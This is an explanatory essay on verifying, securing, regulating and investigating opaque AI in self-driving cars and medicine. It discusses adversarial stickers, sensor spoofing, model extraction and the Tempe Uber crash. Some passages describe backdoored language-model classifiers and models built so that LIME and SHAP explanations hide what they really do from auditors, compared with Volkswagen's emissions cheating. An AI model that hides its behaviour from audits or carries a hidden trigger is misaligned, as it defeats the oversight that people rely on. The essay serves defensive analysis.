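Engineers don't have to choose between understanding a system and verifying it when the danger is a collision, the car can measure the gap reliably, and braking is safe. They can leave the driving to an opaque network and understand the part that prevents the crash. After an override, they can state the speed, the gap and the rule that the network's proposal would have broken. They still won't know why the network proposed accelerating. If this happens often, they may need to find out, since each override disturbs traffic. The car that stopped for a cyclist only because of its backup rules had a fault in its network that the safety layer concealed.

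A monitor also prevents only the harms that its rules describe. The Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses could have kept a safe distance from every object around them, so a gap rule would not have stopped them. An engineer could easily add a rule against passing a bus with its stop arm out, but to apply it the monitor would have to recognise the stop arm. Lidar points that show only where solid objects are would not be enough for that. That part of the safety layer would probably need a learned model, which engineers would have to test, explain or verify like any other.

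## Does explaining a system protect it from attack or expose it?

Explanations can help engineers find a driving system's weak points, but they can also reveal them to an attacker. The risk from attacks needs separate evidence because failure rates from ordinary driving put no upper limit on it. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that engineering guidelines separate safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which someone exploits a weakness to cause harm.

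A failure rate depends on how often each scene occurs, and an attacker can change that. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in one scene in ten million, which may be good enough for ordinary traffic. An attacker who finds one of those scenes can recreate it at a busy junction, where hundreds of cars a day will encounter it. Millions of miles without a failure are no evidence of how the detector will perform at that junction.

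### Altered signs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model err, such as a traffic sign with a specially designed sticker. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks of this kind work on cars that people can buy. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024 and three methods of hiding a stop sign or speed-limit sign from a network. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they designed the alterations using publicly available networks.

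The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network, three times each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations. In the other two, which both tested the same car's stop-sign function, the alteration worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%, so some of the 28 combinations might work occasionally. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, which gave the cars plenty of time to recognise each sign.

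One reason for the low success rate may be that three of the four cars remembered a sign, even 60 seconds after it had disappeared, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it at every moment when it could detect the sign. To make it register a false sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. If the car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability p each time, then

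P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign registers) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the attacker hides a real sign about once in a thousand attempts but makes a false sign register almost every time. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, so the low success rate they found is not evidence that cars resist false signs.

### False sensor signals and forged commands

Attackers can also spoof a sensor by sending it false signals. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to disrupt the lidar that vehicles use to find their position. The position errors exceeded 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, for all three popular positioning algorithms tested. The tests did not use commercial cars, which may combine lidar with other ways of finding their position.

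Fooling one sensor may not change how a car drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They note that if an attacker removes an object from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Many attacks also have to work on several images in a row, because tracking software ignores brief errors. Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system that combines sensors, so the published success rates probably overstate the danger to complete vehicles.

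Neither explaining a neural network that controls braking nor proving something about it would protect a car from forged commands. An attacker who can send commands directly to the brakes does not need to fool any sensor. The computers in a car exchange messages over an internal network, and the most common type, called CAN, has no built-in way to check who sent a message. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile internet connection and showed they could disable its brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

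### How explanations help defenders

An explanation can show which parts of an image a network depends on too heavily. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) covered one part of each traffic-sign image at a time and mapped how often a network misread the sign. The error rate was about 3% when they covered an area at the edge, but 50–59% when they covered one of the four central areas, because speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

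They then retrained the network on partly covered signs, covering the central areas more often. This raised from 1.7% to 53.5% the share of signs for which they could prove that no small sticker would change the network's answer. The map, a simple form of explanation, led to a measurable improvement, but it would also show an attacker which part of the sign matters most.

Defenders can also use explanations to detect an attack in progress. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses attribution, which traces an output back to what influenced it, to flag unusual cases. On a ResNet that classifies very small images (CIFAR-10), the method distinguished four kinds of adversarial image from normal ones with an AUC between 0.88 and 0.98. Even a detector with a good score may not be reliable enough for a car. If it wrongly flagged 1% of normal images and the camera supplied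 ten a second, it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that classify text. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer. If the model's stated reason does not fit the text, it may be a sign of a backdoor. An attacker can manipulate the reason too, so the paper also tests whether the evidence the model quotes would support its answer without the rest of the text.

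### How explanations help attackers

An attacker with a copy of a model can privately try out alterations until one works. Anyone who can use the model can make a rough copy by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Explanations can make this much faster. Suppose a braking model calculates

score = 2 × speed − 3 × distance + 1

The simplest saliency maps are based on the gradient, which is 2 for speed and −3 for distance. One explanation therefore reveals both weights, and one score then reveals the constant.

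Neural networks are harder to copy, but gradients still help attackers. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy of a small network for reading handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only the answer. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries needed roughly tenfold.

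Other explanations reveal much less. *Cutpurse* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied LIME and SHAP on six tabular datasets. Knowing which features the explanation ranked highest gave attackers trying to copy a model no systematic advantage. LIME also reveals the cut-off points it uses to divide each feature into ranges, and these made some copies up to 41 percentage points more faithful to the original. But by default, the cut-offs depend on LIME's background data, not on the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. For models with continuous features, an attack that used no explanations produced copies that matched the original 7 percentage points more often than the published attack that used LIME. Withholding these explanations would therefore do little to prevent copying.

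The results are compatible because a gradient describes the model's own arithmetic, while a ranking or a cut-off contains little information about it. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) argue that faithful explanations from interpretable models are far more useful than post hoc ones to someone trying to copy the model, because they describe its true reasoning. This creates a conflict, since explanations also need to be faithful to count as safety evidence.

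Zhong and colleagues reduce the conflict by adding true but unnecessary conditions to an explanation. If the rule is "brake if an object is within 15 metres", the explanation might be "an object was within 15 metres and the speed was above 40 km/h". The car brakes whenever both conditions hold, so the explanation is faithful in their sense. It hides the fact that speed is irrelevant from someone trying to copy the system, but also from an engineer who sees only the explanation.

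It is unclear how much a copied model would help someone attack a real car. Wang and colleagues calculated that some published attacks would succeed at most 6.6% of the time in hiding a sign from a car that remembers signs, even if the attacker knew everything about the model. In medicine, privacy may be the larger concern. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructs a person's private data from a report of their Shapley values, which could matter if a hospital shared such reports or somebody stole them.

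### Explanations that hide what a model does

A developer can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) used data on criminal justice and credit to show that a model can discriminate in real cases while explanations from both methods hide the discrimination. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, and the model can behave differently on these than on real cases. Volkswagen similarly designed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests.

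In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result on data from COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest, and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias. These combinations help against known tricks, but a developer who knows which one an auditor uses may be able to build a model that evades it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that this kind of deception remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

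These experiments concern discrimination, but the same weakness would matter for a braking system. A manufacturer could supply saliency maps that highlight pedestrians while the network in the car relies on something else. An auditor can guard against this by obtaining the exact software that runs in the car and testing it on scenes the manufacturer has not seen.

### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

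In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret, because users can easily change it. Security engineers now apply this principle to systems in general, which should be safe even if an attacker knows their design.

A learned model has no equivalent of a key that can be changed after a leak. If its parameters leak, the manufacturer has to retrain and retest it, and the new version may share the old one's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also fooled a car's stop-sign function without knowing anything about its network, so secrecy did not protect it. Manufacturers still have reason to hide a design, because doing so can slow attackers down. But a safety case that depends on secrecy fails as soon as somebody copies the model or extracts it from a car they have bought.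 Certified defences avoid this problem because their mathematical proofs hold even against an attacker who knows the whole design, as *CertMask* (2025) points out.

The case for disclosure to auditors is much stronger than the case for disclosure to the public. An auditor with the model, the training data and the internal explanations can find a weakness and have it repaired before outsiders learn of it. Publishing the same material would also help attackers. The Royal Society gives the example of tax returns. If everyone knew which features make the authorities suspect evasion, evaders would change those features. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach when they reported the weakness to the manufacturer and did not name the car.

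A manufacturer can also prove some things about an explanation to people who are not allowed to see the model. *ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to prove that an explanation was correctly calculated from a particular confidential model. This stops a company from inventing an explanation or switching models. The proof cannot show whether the company trained the model to give innocent-looking explanations, so some auditors still need direct access to the model.

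### Threat analysis and redundant sensors

Security engineering relies mostly on methods that do not require understanding the model. It starts with threat analysis. Engineers list what an attacker might try to control, such as the brake commands, and work out how the attacker could reach it. They then rate each route by its difficulty and the harm it could cause. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, sets out this process for a vehicle's whole life but does not prescribe specific technologies.

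Redundant sensors make many attacks harder, but only if the system can manage without the sensor under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed recorded camera and radar data and ran them through two object detectors that combine both sensors. Strongly blurring the camera images, as sound waves can do by shaking the camera's stabiliser, lowered both detectors' precision scores by about 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered them by only about 3%. The detectors relied mainly on the camera, so the radar could not make up for the blurred images.

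Attacks also undermine the usual calculation for redundancy, which assumes that sensors' errors are independent. An attacker may be able to make several sensors fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that uses one object to fool both camera and lidar. A runtime monitor has the same weakness if it takes its distance readings from a sensor that the attacker controls.

### Certified robustness

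A model's answer is certifiably robust if there is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit would alter it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. One way to obtain a proof is to build the network so that its score cannot change too quickly. If a positive score f(x) means "pedestrian" and a negative one means "no pedestrian", then the answer cannot change within a distance of

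r = |f(x)| / K

K is the most the score can change per unit of change in the image. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values. If f(x) = 0.6 and K = 1, any change to the image smaller than 0.6 leaves the answer the same.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this method to build a network with two billion parameters. It classified 41.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, while ordinary networks classify well over 80% correctly. For 22.4% of images, the classification was both correct and certified against changes of up to 1. This guarantee is very narrow. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in each of three colours, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.7, which already exceeds the limit, and a sticker changes hundreds of pixels completely.

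Proofs against stickers therefore assume a maximum size for the altered area and cover any change within it. The defence that Saxena and colleagues used has 36 masks, arranged so that at least one fully covers a small square sticker wherever it is. The network classifies the image once with each mask. If the answers differ, the defence adds a second mask to check the ones that disagree with the majority. A sign is certified if the network reads the clean image correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. The defence cannot then return a wrong answer when a sticker is added, because applying the mask that covers the sticker restores the right one.

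These are their results for a ResNet on 2,000 German sign images, with a sticker that covers 2.4% of the image:

| | Normal training | Training on covered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no sticker, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Correct, no sticker, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct, with sticker, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, with sticker and defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against every such sticker | 4.8% | 60.0% |

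The stickers in the test targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who targeted the defence might push accuracy below 85.7%. On these images, however, no single sticker of that size could push it below 60.0%. The defence raises the error rate on ordinary signs from 0.8% to 6.3% and requires up to 666 runs of the network for each image. The proof does not cover a larger sticker or two separate ones, and the researchers added all the stickers digitally instead of photographing real ones.

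### Signed updates and incident response

No defence stops every attack, so manufacturers also need to detect attacks and repair cars quickly. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to Jeep owners so they could install the repair themselves. Many cars now receive updates over the internet, which is faster but means that anyone who takes over the update system could alter thousands of cars at once. To protect updates, manufacturers use digital signatures, and the car installs only updates with a signature made with the manufacturer's secret key. The signature method can be public, as Kerckhoffs recommended. A valid signature shows where the software came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is safe.

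UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in the countries that apply it. It has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity and show that it has assessed the risks to each type of vehicle and tested the protections. It must also monitor its vehicles for attacks, respond to them and report to the authorities at least once a year. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. Regulation 155 does not require the manufacturer to explain its machine-learning models. Approval depends mainly on how a company manages risk, so it does not show that a car would resist a particular attack.

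When a car brakes for no apparent reason, engineers have to find out whether the cause was an altered scene, a false sensor signal or a forged command, because each needs a different repair. An explanation of the neural network may help them identify an altered scene, but to identify a forged command they need a record of the messages on the car's internal network.

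## What do regulators and crash investigators need to know?

Regulators and crash investigators both have to judge systems they did not build. Regulators decide before sale whether thousands of cars will be safe enough, while investigators work out why a particular car crashed. FMVSS 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking, relies on a fixed set of track tests. This approach is harder to apply to a car that does all the driving, because no list of tests can cover every situation it will meet.

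### How the EU approves driverless cars

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the EU's approval law for fully automated vehicles, does not require an interpretable model. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses how the regulation deals with opacity instead. Eriksson starts from three forms of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell described: companies keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and learned models work in ways that even experts cannot follow. Eriksson adds a fourth, behaviour that emerges only when a car interacts with an open physical environment and that nobody could find by inspecting the model.

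The regulation reduces the problem by limiting where the cars drive. The version the European Commission first adopted covered only vehicles that stay within a predefined area, follow a fixed route or park themselves. The manufacturer sets further limits, such as not driving in snow, and the car must recognise when it is about to exceed them and come to a safe stop. EU law also allows only 1,500 new vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added safety requirements for automated parking so that the EU can lift the 1,500-vehicle limit for that use first.

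Within those limits, authorities test what the whole car does in set scenarios rather than how its parts work. If another road user moves into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed and β is a deceleration of 6 m/s². The car has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. Only half of τ counts because the car is already slowing during that time. At 50 km/h, the limit is 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. This limit applies in any weather, whereas the FMVSS 127 tests use only dry roads.

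The EU rule is more lenient than FMVSS 127 about hidden pedestrians. The car only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could hit a child at 30 km/h and still meet this requirement. FMVSS 127 allows no contact when a car travelling at 50 km/h encounters a child emerging from behind parked cars.

The manufacturer must also explain its design in writing, listing every input and describing how each one affects the car's behaviour. The authority makes spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical". The manufacturer's description could be complete for a handwritten braking rule, but it can only be general for a camera network whose inputs are millions of pixel values.

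After approval, the manufacturer has to report serious crashes immediately and send the authority a safety report every year. This monitoring is essential because the regulation's suggested target, at most one death per ten million hours of driving, is impossible to check beforehand. By the same arithmetic as for test miles, showing that a vehicle meets the target would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would need about four and a half years to drive that many hours.

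Eriksson concludes that the regulation never resolves the risks before approval and has made the public subjects in a continuing experiment. This description is fair, since pedestrians do not choose to take part. But any approval system would leave much of this uncertainty, because the cars accumulate the necessary hours of driving only once they are in use. A more avoidable weakness is that manufacturers send their reports to authorities, not to the public. The European Transport Safety Council's opinion piece *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* calls for an EU agency to investigate serious collisions and publish its findings.

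Regulators can find a driving system unacceptable by watching it drive, without knowing how its network works. In June 2026, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject Tesla's supervised driving system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). The system falls outside Regulation 2022/1426 because it relies on a human supervisor, but EU governments may vote on it on 15 December (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

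### The new UN rules

Governments adopted the same June 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles under two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such arrangement.

UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month later. The secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles expected this to happen in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object.

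The rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. To show that it does, manufacturers rely mainly on a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring on the road. A co-chair of the drafting group said these matter more than strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Governments disagreed about whether to regulate AI itself. France's expert argued that trust depends on transparency and on being able to check that a system works properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Russia's expert considered it impossible to verify the performance of AI systems. He proposed treating AI as ordinary software, with no design requirements, and handling the risks through audits, according to another GlobalAutoRegs session report.

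The adopted rules are closer to the Russian position. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes them as technology neutral, with uniform performance requirements. The drafting group can still propose changes, and its final proposals for the next phase are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

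### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is one of two voluntary standards that help manufacturers build the safety case. It extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI and covers the whole life of a learned component, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring in use. It treats explainability as one of several properties, such as robustness, that may support safety, and does not require an interpretable model.

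UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should contain and requires an independent assessment of it. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a set of tests. Manufacturers must also choose measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. For example, they could count illegal passes to check a claim that a car always stops for school buses.

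Explainability is more prominent in aviation. Delseny and colleagues list seven main challenges in certifying machine learning: explainability, verifiability, estimating the probability of failure, resilience, writing specifications, data quality and robustness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly includes explainability in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, and distinguishes between the needs of different audiences. Pilots and other users need understandable information at the right moment. Developers, authorities and accident investigators need to understand how the model behaves, and EASA wants the aircraft to record the data needed for this.

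The difference is partly because EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A pilot often has minutes to consider a system's recommendation, but a driverless car has no user to do this. The guidance is also not binding law, although EASA published a first regulatory proposal based on it in November 2025.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

Few of the transparency duties in the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply directly to cars. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. Article 2(2) excludes AI safety components of cars and aircraft from this and nearly all the Act's other duties, so a manufacturer of a braking network has no duty under Article 13 today. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems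 into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers AI in a medical device if the device needs an outside safety assessment, so it would probably cover the ventilator model that Jia and colleagues studied. The provider must state the system's accuracy and known risks and describe any features that help explain its output. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

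| System | Transparency duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Braking or driving network | None directly; future vehicle rules must take the requirements into account | No date |
| Voice assistant in a car | Tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | Make the output interpretable and provide instructions (Article 13) | 2 August 2028 |
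| Software that prioritises emergency patients | The same duties, plus a patient's right to an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86) | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for the uses listed in Annex III, so it doesn't cover most medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed treating medical devices more like cars, which would remove the direct duties under Article 13.

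### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019. Uber's system had kept a log of what it detected, which allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the final seconds:

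| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
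| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Yes |

The system detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 71 km/h, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

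When the system finally recognised the danger, it waited one second before responding, because Uber was worried about false alarms and had programmed in a delay. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If braking as hard as the system's limits allowed could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system would do so. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

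Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres away when the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so it could still have stopped. When the system detected that she was in the car's path, the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop.

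Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at under 16 km/h in the other three.

The operator was supposed to be the final safeguard but had been streaming a television show on a phone. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for much of the trip and looking up about a second before impact. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one several months before the crash.

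The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors were Herzberg's impairment and decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

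None of these findings depends on knowing why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Investigators saw in the log that the classification kept changing, and learned from Uber's engineers and documents what the system did when that happened. They could identify the lost tracking history and the one-second delay as faults without interpreting any neural network. Uber later reran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the time of impact.

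### What would be harder with an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network might leave no list of objects and classifications. Investigators would then know what the cameras recorded and what the car did, but not whether the network failed to detect Herzberg, mispredicted her movement, or detected her but planned badly. Each fault needs a different repair. A one-second delay in ordinary code outside the network would still be easy to find.

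Investigators could recover some of the missing information by experiment. If the car had stored its sensor data and the exact software version, they could rerun the network on the original images, then edit the images to remove the bicycle or move Herzberg to a crossing and see whether the planned path changed. They could also train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, as Cercola and colleagues did, to check whether it contained information about Herzberg. A positive result would show that the information was present, but not that the network used it. Both methods require access to the model.

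If an end-to-end system produces intermediate results, as UniAD does, the manufacturer could log them to preserve much of the evidence available in Tempe. A driving model's written reasons would not replace this evidence, since they may not have influenced the path.

Investigators might also find it harder to trace the fault to a human decision. In Tempe, people had chosen the one-second delay and could explain why. If a network had learned to ignore pedestrians away from crossings because its training data contained too few of them, investigators would have had to examine how Uber collected the data.

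### What the car has to record

*Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (Balcombe, 2023) presents a scenario that a UN telecommunications group used, in which a self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The group wanted the car's data to show whether and when the system detected Molly, recognised her as human, recognised the risk of a collision and responded. For a modular system, a log with accurate times could answer all of these questions without explaining why the network classified her as it did.

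A record that met only the EU's current requirements would not have shown the changing classifications in the Tempe crash. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a driverless vehicle to record events such as the start of emergency braking, a detected collision or a system failure. Each entry contains the location, the software version, the time and, where appropriate, the reason. The list does not include object classifications. The time needs to be accurate only to within a second, but in Tempe the impact came only 1.2 seconds after the system recognized the danger.

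The drafters of the UN rules considered more detailed records. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal on recording detected objects from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from May to record images for seven seconds before and after an event, which would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe. The working party revised the recording requirements again before the final vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

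Images and object lists are most useful together because investigators can compare what was visible with what the system detected. If an end-to-end network has no object list, the images matter more because investigators need them to rerun the model.

### Who has to prove what in court

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

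Opacity could make this very hard to prove, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understood form. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

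A further presumption covers technically complex products. Even after disclosure, the injured person may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, for example because they would have to explain how an AI system works internally. If they can show that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. Complexity alone, such as a car's use of a neural network, is not enough to trigger the presumption. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

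Lawyers can also build a case from a system's behaviour. In 2022, an Australian court fined the hotel-booking company Trivago A$44.7 million for misleading customers about its rates. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* reports that the regulator's expert showed, without full access to the ranking algorithm, that it did not behave as the company claimed. It warns that such work needs deep expertise and will probably be expensive, which is a larger obstacle for an injured pedestrian than for a regulator.

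The directive gives manufacturers only an indirect incentive to make their models explainable. Suppose a car brakes for no apparent reason on a motorway and the car behind hits it. The quality of the manufacturer's records then matters more than whether the model is interpretable. If the records show debris on the road, the manufacturer may be able to prove that braking was reasonable, even if nobody can explain the network. If it has neither records nor an explanation, it will find a presumption of defect hard to rebut.

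An explanation can also help the injured person. Uber's one-second delay was simple to understand, and a court could easily have treated it as a defect. A manufacturer that thinks only about lawsuits might therefore prefer a system whose faults are harder to identify. The disclosure rules and presumptions weaken that incentive because they shift some of the cost of an unexplained crash from the injured person to the manufacturer.

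## Is it acceptable to rely on a system that nobody can explain?

Regulators already let carmakers sell braking systems that use neural networks nobody can explain. Philosophers disagree about whether people should rely on such systems. Most of the debate has been about medicine, where doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work.

### The comparison with drugs

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge AI by its results. His argument, which Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) examine in *“Just” accuracy?*, has roughly five steps:

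1. Experts can justify a decision by explaining it only where they understand the causes well. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear a load.
2. Medicine often lacks this kind of knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood.
3. Careful testing justifies these treatments, because it shows that they work.
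4. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will suffer missed diagnoses or needless tests.
5. Hospitals should therefore choose a model by its tested accuracy and use it only for the task on which they tested it.

London adds that doctors have harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons once preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false.

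The fourth step holds only where the simpler model is less accurate, which varies by task. The fifth sets a strict standard, because London wants the model compared with ordinary care in trials, then checked further after a hospital starts using it.

London also reads the asthma case differently from Caruana and colleagues, arguing that the pneumonia models correctly predicted deaths under usual care and that the mistake would have been to use them to decide who needed that care. London is right, but Caruana's team noticed the danger because one of their models was readable. If they had only had an opaque model, the first warning might have come from a trial in which hospitals sent asthma patients home.

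### Why a network is not much like a drug

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that drugs are the wrong comparison, because an AI system that predicts complications is more like a radiography machine than a tablet. Anyone can swallow a tablet, but only specialists may operate a radiography machine. Hospitals require operators to be trained because complex tools can fail in ways that a user has to recognise and control.

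Users have good reason to learn when a system fails, but they can often do so without knowing how it works inside. A driver who knows from test results that a braking system performs badly in low sun can take more care at sunset. An explanation is more valuable when testers have found no pattern in the failures.

Test results also remain useful for longer for a drug than for a network. Next year's lithium tablets will contain the same substance as the ones in the trial, whereas a network may change with every update. By London's argument, a network therefore needs much more testing than a drug.

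Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital doesn't have to choose between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers can use explanations to discard medically implausible models before a trial begins. This could save money and protect patients. But developers may also trust a false theory, as in London's mastectomy example, and discard a good model because its reasoning looks wrong to them.

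### Decisions that need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Robbins's daughter has to explain herself when she hits her brother, because she has hurt him, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. Robbins thinks it is as odd to demand that all AI be explainable as it would be to demand this of all children.

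One of Robbins's examples is software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because an operator is no worse off when it misses a case than without it. Robbins acknowledges in a footnote that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves. If these percentages are shares of cardiac arrests detected, even operators who relied on the software completely would catch 20 more in every hundred. But the seven it would miss might include some that an attentive operator would have caught.

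Another example is software that classifies moles as cancerous or harmless. Dermatologists find it hard to say exactly what a cancerous mole looks like, and nobody requires them to. Robbins describes the consequence of the software's decision as a biopsy, but this overlooks patients whose cancer the software misses. The software also did worse on dark skin. Robbins treats this as a performance fault, which is reasonable because testing each skin colour separately would reveal it.

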